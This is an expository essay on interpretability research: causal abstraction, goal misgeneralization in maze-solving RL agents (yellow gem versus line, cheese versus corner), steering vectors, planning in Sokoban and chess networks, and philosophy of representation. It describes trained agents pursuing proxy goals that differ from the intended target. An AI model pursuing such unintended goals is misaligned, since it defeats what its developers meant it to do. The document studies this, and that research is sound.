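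XOR is an easy test, though. It has four possible inputs, so there are only 16 combinations of a current input and a source for the patch, and a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. Fewer algorithms might pass on richer tasks. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if we only want it to let us predict and control the network.

### Any algorithm in any network

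Richer tasks do not help if researchers may describe the activations in any way they like. A direction is a linear description, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets these conditions:

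- Someone could in principle list all the possible inputs one by one, as with sentences.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, some activation exists that leads to each possible output.
- The network is big enough for its units to be divided among the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

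The maps must be reversible, and the theorem covers interventions that use values some input could produce. Sutter and colleagues argue that the first four conditions hold at least approximately for many language models. The last condition doesn't limit anyone explaining a network that works.

A small case shows why the theorem is plausible. Suppose a middle layer holds the two XOR inputs unchanged, and later layers compute the answer from them. Suppose we also claim that the network uses the variable V, "both inputs are 1", and answers 1 if at least one input is 1 and V is false. The map relabels each activation with a value of V and the input it came from. If we copy "V is true" from the input (1, 1) into the input (0, 1), the algorithm answers 0. No real input has the label "V is true, input (0, 1)", so the map can attach it to any unused activation that makes the later layers answer 0,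 such as (1.1, 1.1) if they treat 1.1 like 1. The map can do the same for every other combination, so the algorithm gets a perfect score however the later layers compute XOR.

The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some, using small reversible neural networks as the non-linear maps. They first tested a network with three layers of 16 units that decides whether two pairs are alike. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares the results for the two pairs scored well in the early layers and much worse in the third. With non-linear maps, it scored nearly perfectly in all three. The conclusion that the variables become hard to find late in the network therefore depends on using only linear maps.

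They then applied the maps to untrained networks with random weights. On the task with pairs, the most complex map reached more than 80%. On a version of the task with Mary and John, the scores were perfect for randomly initialised language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

Random networks do not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover them. They can still score well because interchange-intervention accuracy counts only answers given after a patch, and every patch goes through the map. Their activations still identify the input and can still lead to any answer, so the map can compute the answer itself and insert an activation that produces it.

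As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to score almost perfectly. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start of training, while maps with one or two layers did so only later. The scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

### What each restriction assumes

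Philosophers faced this problem before it arose for neural networks. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states counts, claims that a system implements a particular computation become trivial. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the new theorem as a stronger version of that argument and accepts it. On its account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a stated class of maps. If the class is unrestricted, every claim the theorem covers is true and comes with a method for controlling the network in the algorithm's terms, but such a claim need not explain much.

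Their example is a circuit for the task with pairs. It works out whether the first pair matches, and separately gets the final answer from all four items at once. It never works out whether the second pair matches. That result is still recoverable, because the second pair matches exactly when the final answer agrees with the first result. So under a suitable map, this circuit implements the algorithm that compares two results. The price is that setting one of the algorithm's variables requires replacing whole functions in the circuit, not overwriting a single value. (Whether the recovered result also counts as something the circuit represents depends on further philosophical criteria.)

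The maps were strikingly hard to learn for one algorithm in the experiments, which first copies the first item of the first pair and scored about 50% with every kind of map. This was not true for the other algorithms for that task or for the one for the task with Mary and John, so the difficulty Geiger and colleagues cite does not remove the practical threat. Researchers therefore have to restrict the maps in some way, and each proposed restriction relies on an assumption.

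Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks store variables along directions. There is a good deal of evidence for this in language models, and Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a large pretrained one. But some small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, learn to repeat a sequence by storing each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as the size of the activation. A linear method could miss such a variable, leading researchers to conclude that the network lacks it. Linear maps can also produce misleading results. Sutter and colleagues found that they sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map has learned part of the task. The disputed direction in GPT-2's MLP was also linear.

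Another proposal is to allow complex maps but penalize complexity, so that an algorithm that needs only a simple map counts as better supported. This requires a common scale for weighing extra accuracy against extra complexity. Researchers proposed several such scales in the dispute about probes, including Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, but did not agree on which to use. Even without a scale, one can compare the same map across networks. Simpler maps suffice as training goes on, and this seems to be evidence about the network, since the task and the algorithm stay the same.

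The third proposal, to demand generalisation, has the strongest support in these experiments. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A map that had found the network's own way of tracking the two people should have worked with any names. Geiger and colleagues make generalisation the main test of a good explanation. If a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by working out whether each pair matches, she should also manage with arrows, because she can use the same procedure. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a language model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task.

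Generalisation is not a complete safeguard either. The direction in GPT-2's MLP kept its effect on new names, places and sentence templates, so it passed a test that the non-linear map failed. Researchers can test a direction only on the new inputs they think to try, and choosing those inputs assumes a definition of the task. Geiger and colleagues concede that researchers often have only a vague and partial description of the task.

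## Colour and shape in maze agents

The researchers who searched GPT-2 for a direction already knew what it should encode, because the task requires the model to work out which name occurs twice. For an agent trained to reach a yellow line, researchers can't tell from the task what a direction should encode. A person would describe the target by its colour and shape, but the network may divide up the picture differently.

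### The yellow line and the yellow gem

The mazes came from Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent trained for 200 million steps on mazes with a yellow line in a random place, so it could not use location as a cue. The researchers then put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, a conflict test like the cat with elephant skin. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in a sample of 102, leaving out cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. They report consistent behaviour across several random seeds in each of their experiments.

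Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from the same code and found flaws in the images. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels but shrinks it to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent, which leaves each square of a large maze only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 mazes, the shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20%. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow, and the red line contained a few yellow pixels.

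For this reason they call the original result relatively weak. If the two objects vanish independently, roughly 40% of the pictures show only the gem, 40% show both objects, 10% show only the line and 10% show neither. An agent with no preference, which goes to the only object it can detect and otherwise chooses at random, would then reach the gem first in 40 + 20 + 5 = 65% of the mazes. Even an agent that always chose a visible line over a gem would reach the gem first in 45% of them. The observed 89% is well above both figures, so the missing objects probably inflated the preference for the gem but did not create it.

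The missing lines could also have affected what the agent learned. Because its target was often absent from the picture, the agent may have learned both to steer towards yellow and to search, for example by following the left-hand wall.

### A maze small enough to retrain a hundred times

To remove these flaws, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and fixed the maze at 5 × 5 squares. They also removed dead ends, so an agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained on the yellow line preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment.

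They then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Each agent trained for 10 million steps and was then tested on the same 1,000 new mazes, each with two objects.

The researchers measure preference as the share of mazes in which the agent reaches a given object first. They measure capability as the average number of steps the agent takes to reach either object, which is about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random. Both measures are necessary because an agent that wanders until it bumps into something may reach one object more often without steering towards it. The average can be misleading, though. An agent that finished 600 mazes in 4 steps and got stuck in the other 400 until the 500-step limit would average about 200 steps, despite being fully capable in most mazes. The researchers say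 this rarely happened.

An agent that pursues only the gem will not always reach it first, since the other object may lie on its route. To estimate how often this happens, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, which it stepped on about 20% of the time on its way to the line. They therefore treat reaching an object first 80% of the time as a full preference for it, 50% as no preference, and 20% as a full preference for the other object. A figure well above 80% would suggest that the agent steers around the other object, since an agent that ignored it would step on it more often. The 20% estimate comes from one agent, and an agent that chose routes differently could give a somewhat different figure.

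### The colour of the line changes the answer

In mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem and stayed capable. Several were just as capable but had no preference. A researcher who trained only a handful could easily have missed these agents, which may be why the original experiment looked consistent across seeds.

The researchers then tested the same agents with a green line instead of a red one. Many now preferred the line to the gem, although others still preferred the gem. Only the line's colour had changed, but someone who had run only this second test might have concluded that many of the agents follow shape.

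Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on the agent's separate grids for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is 255, the highest possible value, in the red and green grids and 0 in the blue one. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and earns the same reward in each case.

Suppose one agent uses only the green grid and another uses only the red grid. If the maze background is black, which is 0 in the red, green and blue grids, an object with a value of 0 in the grid an agent uses is invisible to that agent.

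| Objects in the maze | Visible in the green grid | Visible in the red grid |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Green line and yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Red line and green line | Green line only | Red line only |

The agent that uses the green grid goes to the gem in the first test because it cannot detect the line. If it then chooses the green line over the gem in the second test, it seems to have switched from following colour to following shape, although it has used the green grid throughout.

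The table also shows that the choice of grid only partly explains which object an agent picks, since both objects may be visible in its grid. The green line and the yellow gem are equally bright in the green grid, so an agent that uses only this grid and reliably picks the line must respond to some difference in form. "A bright line in the green grid" would describe its target better than "yellow" or "line". Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the misgeneralization happens mostly through colour, which seems right for the first test but incomplete for the second.

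In their first experiment the backgrounds were textured, not black, and the agents' choices differed more between the red and green lines than one would expect from the table. The researchers suspected the textures, whose colours are spread unevenly over the three grids and could make an object easier to detect in one grid than in another. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. On grey backgrounds, where every line stands out in all three grids, the difference disappeared, but many more agents lost some of their ability to reach either object.

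### How much the colour grids explain

If the choice of grid explains the agents' behaviour, an agent that prefers a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because it would be using the green grid in both cases. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this on the 100 agents trained with black backgrounds. Between a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if they used both grids.

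A straight line fitted to the first preference accounts for 56% of the variation between agents in the second (R² = 0.56). The researchers had expected a closer relation. Chance in the test mazes can't explain much of the remaining variation, because testing on 1,000 mazes measures each agent's preference to within about three percentage points. Some of it may arise because a straight line poorly fits preferences that bunch near 20% and 80%. The rest probably reflects real differences between agents that the choice of grid does not capture.

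One agent, Agent-8894, prefers the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned to look for lines and, less strongly, for green. The paper's main text and appendix place it in opposite corners of the same plot but give the same order of preference. This agent comes closest to following shape in the ordinary sense, and the same training procedure also produced agents that reliably go to the gem.

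In an appendix, Ramanauskas and Şimşek report the result that fits worst. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears only in the red grid, so they expected the agents to be alike. They then tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally bright in the red grid. An agent looking for a bright line there should choose the yellow line, but about half of the agents pursued the line and half the gem. The researchers say they cannot explain this.

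In other tests, the same agents chose between a red line and a blue or green one. Some reached the red line first more than 80% of the time, which suggests that they avoided the other line. The researchers wonder whether these agents respond to blue and green lines as they do to walls. If so, the green in a yellow line might make them less likely to choose it. That would explain why an agent might choose the red gem, but not why only half of the agents do.

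### Rare agents among 512

A hundred agents are enough to reveal a common alternative but not a rare one, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is 255 in all three colour grids, which gave the agents more ways to detect the target. They then tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair.

Some of the unusual agents are easy to interpret. Two did not prefer the white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue grid, which is the only one in which the two colours differ. Others are stranger:

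- Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 to strongly prefer a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.
- Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue, and it had a marked preference for purple lines.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference at all and was highly capable in every test.

The researchers searched a large table of results for oddities, and such a search will always turn up something. They dismiss one finding, an agent that slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, because its preferences were so close to 50%. But chance in the test mazes could hardly produce a preference as strong as Agent-439's over 1,000 mazes, so that agent does differ from the other 511. The frequency of such agents is much less certain, because the estimate rests on a single case. If the true rate is 1 in 512, a developer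 who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of getting one, and would need to train about 1,500 to have a 95% chance.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that large commercial models could have similar outliers. Testing this the same way would require training such a model hundreds of times, which they consider infeasible. They also warn that an explanation of one trained network's behaviour may not hold for another trained by the same procedure with a different seed.

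### Many networks from one procedure

This variation is an example of underspecification, as described by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the kind they trained on. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable, although they may behave differently on other kinds of data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their seeds. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs but varied far more on corrupted ones. Copies of BERT with different seeds also varied in how much they relied on shortcuts involving gender.

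The cat and dog classifier was also underspecified, since 2,187 rules had a perfect training score. But counting the rules that fit the data does not show how often training produces each one. The maze agents' reward did not favour either grid, yet most agents trained on textured backgrounds behaved as if they used the green one. Changing the backgrounds changed the mix of agents, although every agent still learned to reach a yellow line. The architecture and other training details probably affect the mix too, and the only direct way to measure the mix is to train many agents.

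The claim that agents trained to reach a yellow line follow colour is therefore about a training procedure, and testing one agent cannot establish it, however many mazes are used. These tests also do not show whether any one agent's preference amounts to having a goal.

### Another maze, where shape counts for more

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape influenced their maze agents' choices more than colour did. The mazes had 8 × 8 squares, each 16 pixels wide, and the targets were crosses, plus signs, diamonds and rings in red, blue or black. They trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations and tested it on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never been a target. Other agents trained on a second target after the first, and some of these also trained with a distractor, an object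 that earned no reward. They trained 298 agents in total.

Each object was given a score, like a chess rating, to summarise an agent's choices. The difference between two objects' scores determines how likely the agent is to reach one before the other. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were therefore fairly orderly, although many had never trained in a maze with two objects.

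They also fitted a model that predicts an agent's choices from the targets it trained on. The model gives each feature a strength, which reflects how far training on that feature raises the agent's preference for other objects that have it. These are the strengths of the features that served as targets:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus sign | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
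| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Shape was a stronger feature than colour on average, but the diamond was weaker than red or blue. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Researchers who had used only one of these targets would have concluded that agents follow shape or that they follow colour, depending on the target. Black, the weakest feature, was also the colour of the maze walls, so agents trained on black targets had to rely on shape.

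In the fitted model, training on diamonds also raised the preference for solid circles, which had never been a target, and training on crosses lowered the preference for rings. A solid diamond and a solid circle look similar at 16 pixels wide, so the network may respond to something like "compact blob", which covers two shapes the researchers counted separately.

Earlier training also mattered. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than one that trained only on the red cross. The first stage had already given it a preference for red, which was enough to find the new target, and the second stage strengthened that preference. Two agents that both finish training on red crosses can therefore follow different cues. The order of the stages had a modest effect overall, since a version of the model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices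 almost as well.

These findings are compatible with the preference for the yellow gem, because the networks, pictures and objects were all different. Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to their use of a convolutional network. That can't be the whole explanation, since the agents that preferred the gem also had convolutional networks, though of a different design. Another possible reason is that a cross 16 pixels wide is much easier to distinguish from other shapes than a line that covers only a few pixels or has disappeared.

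The main weakness of their study is that they trained each agent with only one seed. They argue that the large number of related agents partly makes up for this, which is reasonable for the strengths in the table, since each draws on many agents. It is less convincing for the contrast between the red cross and the red diamond, which comes from two training runs. Many of the 100 agents trained on the yellow line changed from the gem to the line, or from one line to the other, when only the seed differed. Measuring how much of the contrast is due to the targets would require training each of those two agents many more times.

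## A maze agent that stores its target in several places

The experiments with yellow lines and gems recorded only where the agents went. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied both the choices and the activations of one agent from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent started at the bottom left of a maze and was trained to reach a piece of cheese, which always lay within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. In testing, the cheese could be anywhere, and the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

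In training, the cheese was often near the corner square rather than in it. The agent still reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, so it must have been able to find cheese near the corner. However, a rule such as "head for the corner, and turn towards the cheese when it is close" would also have earned the full reward. Training did not determine what the agent should do when the cheese was elsewhere.

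The original researchers had trained 15 such agents, each with a cheese region of a different size. The agent whose cheese was always on the corner square never went out of its way for cheese in testing. Agents with larger regions still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

### Which mazes lead to the cheese

These mazes have no loops, so there is only one route between any two squares. Mini and colleagues use "decision square" for the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time.

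To do better, they tried 11 measurements of each maze. Most were distances between landmarks, either in steps along the corridors or in a straight line. They used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Three measurements gave stable results:

| Measurement | Accuracy using it alone | Coefficient with all three | Accuracy using only the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
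| Straight line from cheese to corner | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The negative coefficients mean that the agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grew. Mini and colleagues warn that the sizes of the coefficients are unreliable and trust their signs more. Together, the three measurements predicted 82.4% of the outcomes. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the agent chooses its moves at random, according to the probabilities it computes.

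The last two measurements in the table have a correlation of 0.886, so a regression can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Leaving out either one lowers accuracy by less than a point, but leaving out both lowers it by about five, to the 77.3% that the distance from cheese to corner scores by itself. Correlation between measurements can also reverse a coefficient's sign. The team's first report on the agent, a web post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, included a fourth predictor, the distance from the decision square to the corner. By itself, a longer distance predicted that the agent would reach the cheese less often, but alongside the other predictors it predicted the opposite. The team later treated this as a statistical artefact, though a reader had suggested a simple explanation, that a longer walk makes the corner less attractive.

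To guard against such effects, Mini and colleagues took the six measurements that each had some predictive power alone, refitted the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data, and kept the three whose coefficients never changed sign. They repeated the check with 200 random subsets of the measurements and a second set of 10,000 mazes. This removes unstable predictors, but a measurement's coefficient can also keep the same sign because the measurement is correlated with an unmeasured cause.

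Changing a maze is a better test. In one pair of mazes, the researchers lengthened the walk to the cheese while keeping both straight-line distances fixed, and the agent became far less likely to set off for it. This supports the claim that walking distance affects the agent's choice.

The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is the least certain of the three, although the team had singled it out in advance. An agent that only tried to collect its reward quickly would respond only to the number of steps. In the comments on the first report, the team said that straight-line distance had not helped in some regressions on the second set of mazes. The paper also ran the regression on 13 agents with training regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15. The coefficient for straight-line distance was negative for nine agents, zero for three and positive for one, while the coefficients for the other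 two measurements were negative for all 13.

### Eleven channels that mark the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network produces 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a place in the maze. To find channels that respond to the cheese, the researchers ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and looked at the activations that differed. Channel 55 had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. When they moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They inspected all the channels by eye and found 11 that tracked the cheese.

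They then tested whether these 11 channels carry only the cheese's location by replacing their activations with activations from a different maze. If so, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the location was the same and in 40% when it was different.

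A second measure, the average change in the probabilities of moves across every square of 30 mazes, showed a smaller contrast:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the location of the cheese matters only for the first group of channels. But replacing their activations with those from a maze with the same cheese location still had 70% of the effect of using activations from a random maze. The channels may carry other information about the maze, such as where the walls are. Mixing activations from two mazes may also disturb the later layers in ways unrelated to the cheese.

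### Moving the target by hand

If later layers get the cheese's location from channel 55, writing a false location into it should redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues set one of the channel's 256 activations to +5.5 and ran the rest of the network. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the cheese.

To measure this effect for every square, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the route to the chosen square:

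score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where t is the number of moves. Suppose a route has three moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The product is 0.243, and its cube root is 0.62. The score therefore removes the penalty for long routes, but it is not the share of runs in which the agent follows the route, which here would be 24%.

In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they changed one activation in channel 55 and 0.695 when they changed one in each of the 11 channels. These averages include squares on the way to the corner, where the agent tends to go without intervention. The best available figure for how often the agent followed is an off-the-cuff estimate that a team member gave when a reader of the first report asked about the largest mazes. It was 50% for targets at the top left and 14% for targets at the bottom right.

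One reason the control was partial is that the network has other ways to detect the cheese. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than changing all 11 channels, so the researchers had not found every mechanism involved. Another is that real cheese doesn't always attract the agent either. The agent often ignores cheese at the bottom right, so a false signal there should have no more influence than real cheese does. The edits worked less well for targets farther from the route to the corner. When the researchers copied in the 11 channels from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead. It may have detected the false cheese and treated it like any distant cheese.

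Mini and colleagues call the representation of the cheese redundant because several channels mark the same location, and distributed because the influence on behaviour is spread over these channels and others they did not identify. Small changes to several channels redirected the agent better than a large change to one.

Redundancy would also explain why setting channel 55 to zero only slightly weakened the agent's pursuit of cheese, even though writing a new location into the channel could redirect the agent. In general, when any one of several causes is enough to produce an effect, we learn little about what a cause can do by removing it alone. The channels are not interchangeable, though. Changing channel 88 had much the same effect as changing channel 55, but channel 42 seemed to influence the agent only in certain parts of the maze.

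### Knowing where the cheese is and going there

Channel 55 marks the cheese even in mazes where the agent does not go to it. In those mazes, "this policy tracks the cheese" is true of the activations but not of the moves. A reader of the first report asked why the team described the channel as part of the agent's motivation, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. The team replied that "motivation" was shorthand for all the computation that draws the agent to a location, and that the channel supplies the target.

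Changing channel 55 seems to redirect the agent without changing its goal, just as moving a restaurant's sign can send hungry people to the wrong street without making them any hungrier.

Another intervention gave similar evidence. The researchers took the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese, which they call the cheese vector, and subtracted it as the agent moved through the maze. In 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square, and the agent often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. But the vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original place, and adding the vector did not make the agent pursue cheese more. A vector that represented a general desire for cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was, so this one seems to represent something closer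 to the presence of cheese in a particular place.

Turner, who supervised the project, built a similar vector for the corner. He subtracted the activations for a normal maze from those for a copy with an extra path to the extreme top right. Adding this vector often drew the agent to the corner, and he could get both effects by also subtracting the cheese vector. Subtracting the corner vector had almost no effect, which he could not explain. Perhaps the vector also represents the existence of a path to the corner, so subtracting it does little in mazes without one.

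### One goal, two goals or many habits

There are at least three ways to describe an agent that goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others. It may have one goal, the cheese, and make mistakes. It may have two goals, with features of the maze determining which one it pursues. Or it may have no destination at all, only a collection of local habits such as "step towards nearby cheese" and "prefer corridors that lead up and right". These descriptions make different predictions:

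| Test | One goal with errors | Two goals | Local habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put cheese near the agent but far from the corner | Goes to the cheese | May go to the corner | Depends on nearby squares |
| Start the agent at each square between the decision square and the cheese | Goes to the cheese | Goes to the cheese if it chose it at the decision square | May turn back partway |
| Make the only route to the corner begin with a long detour downwards | No effect on the route it takes | Takes the detour when it pursues the corner | May enter a dead end that leads up or right |

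The existing evidence is strongest against the explanation that the agent has one goal and makes errors in pursuing it. In one test maze, the agent was three squares from the cheese and still went to the corner. Random errors also wouldn't depend on the distance between the cheese and the corner, yet that distance was the strongest predictor of where the agent went.

In a more careful version of the single-goal account, the agent values both places and discounts each by the length of the walk to it. This fits the effect of the number of steps to the cheese. But when the cheese is farther from the corner and the walk to it stays the same, the corner is usually farther from the decision square too, so this agent should choose the cheese more often, whereas the real agent chose it less often. One could make the account fit by defining the goal as "cheese near the corner", which matches the training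 data perfectly. But this builds the influence of the maze into the goal, and then it is hard to say how it differs from having two goals.

Mini and colleagues favour the view that the agent has multiple goals that depend on context. It usually reaches one place or the other competently, and the two vectors affect its pursuit of each more or less separately. The main difficulty for this view is that the agent sometimes reaches neither place. In some mazes it settles in a dead end short of the corner, although adding the corner vector could take it the rest of the way. The first report says that the team had wrongly dismissed such cases as exceptions, and that the agent's goals are richer than "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right". The effects of distance also look more like a gradual change in the strength of two attractions than a switch between two goals.

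The dead ends fit the explanation based on habits, and so does a later study of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*. It found channels in the last convolutional layer that push the agent in particular directions. When the activations of channel 121 sum to a high value, the agent nearly always goes up. In mazes like those in training, the cheese is then almost always up as well. When the sum is high in other mazes, the agent still goes up about 95% of the time, but usually towards the corner. Setting this channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right raised the share in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

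A channel that means "go up" is not necessarily a habit, though. The network has to output a direction, so an agent that first chose a destination and then worked out the route would also have such channels near the end of the network. Telling the two possibilities apart requires knowing what activates channel 121. The channel is more like the last step in pursuing a goal if it responds to the whole route to the corner, and more like a habit if it responds only to the squares around the agent.

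The second test in the table would also help, and the researchers' method of mapping the agent's preferred move at every square could supply the data. In a typical map, the moves lead to the cheese from nearby squares and towards the corner from elsewhere. That pattern is consistent with all three descriptions, except for the simplest version of the one-goal-with-errors description. A route on which the agent set off for the cheese and then reliably turned back would be much harder to reconcile with a fixed choice of destination. The regressions can't detect such reversals because they record only whether each run ended at the cheese.

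### Targets and plans in other games

This agent may have separate channels for its target because its task is simple. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, studied a game called Heist, in which an agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before reaching a gem. The network used the same channels for all four objects and varied the strength of the activations with the current target. In mazes without locks, where any order would work, it still took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and it could still navigate the maze.

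This agent fits the description of several goals chosen by context better than the cheese-seeking agent does, because its activations changed markedly each time it collected an object. The author cautions that adding a constant might redirect the agent through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Another experiment therefore deserves more weight, because it set activations to zero, which is within their normal range. When this was done in the regions around every object but one, the agent went to the remaining object every time.

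Some networks also represent the route to a target, which is evidence against a description purely in terms of local habits. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, how the agent would later step onto it and which way it would push a box off it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described how a Sokoban network builds its plan. Certain channels mark the direction a box will move from each square. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and removes the last few steps of a path that meets an obstacle. Nobody has shown that the cheese agent's network contains anything like this. The cheese agent also has no memory between moves,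 whereas the recurrent Sokoban network carries its activations forward.

A network may look ahead without acting on the result. In the chess network Leela, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) patched the activations for the square where the third move of the best line would end. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%, so the network uses information about a future move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that the opponent's moves are also decodable, even where patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network uses them.

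*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions a chess network seems to find and then lose, and attributes the loss to learned preferences that override its look-ahead. On this account, the failures come from a conflict between two working mechanisms, although the network's behavior alone would suggest that it pursues the right goal and sometimes miscalculates. The cheese agent's trips to the corner could have a similar cause, since channel 55 still marks the cheese while the agent walks away from it.

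## What a state is about when two features always occur together

To say that channel 55 marks the cheese is to say that its activations are about the cheese. In the agent's training mazes, the cheese always looked much the same, and reaching it was the only way to earn a reward. "Cheese", "thing that looks like this" and "source of reward" therefore referred to the same square in each maze.

Philosophers of mind have long debated a similar question about animals. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend borrowing the philosophers' distinction between a representation's vehicle, the internal state that does the representing, and its content, what it represents. Probes and patches can help locate a vehicle, but finding its content also takes a theory of what gives a state its content. For example, such a theory should explain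 why a thought is about blossoms forming and not about the sun shining, a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*.

### The frog and the pellet

The standard example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are nearly always flies. Biologists have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a visual area of its brain, responds to moving dark spots and controls the capture of prey (Baker, Lange and colleagues, *Use and usability*, 2026). Does the tectum's state represent flies, food or small dark moving things?

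The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog and the frog snaps at it. On this theory, the state's content is "fly or pellet", so the frog was right. Any mistake can be explained away like this, by adding its cause to the content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with a horse that, in poor light, triggers the state that dogs usually trigger. The problem is to say why that state represents dogs and not "dogs, or horses in poor light".

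We can't explain a mistake by citing a state that can't be wrong. We want to say that the frog swallowed the pellet because its visual state represented food when there was none. Baker and colleagues give another example, in which a person reaches to the wrong side of an object while wearing glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The person's visual states carry as much information about the object's location as they would without the glasses, so a theory based only on information gives no reason to say that they misrepresent it.

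Even if a frog had never encountered a pellet, it would be unclear what the frog's visual state represents, because a fly is both food and a small dark moving thing. Baker and colleagues mention studies in which frogs reportedly kept up their normal prey-catching behavior when cardboard cutouts with the shape and movement of worms replaced real worms. This suggests that frogs detect prey by shape and movement, but it doesn't show whether the visual state represents those features or uses them to represent food.

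### Four theories of content

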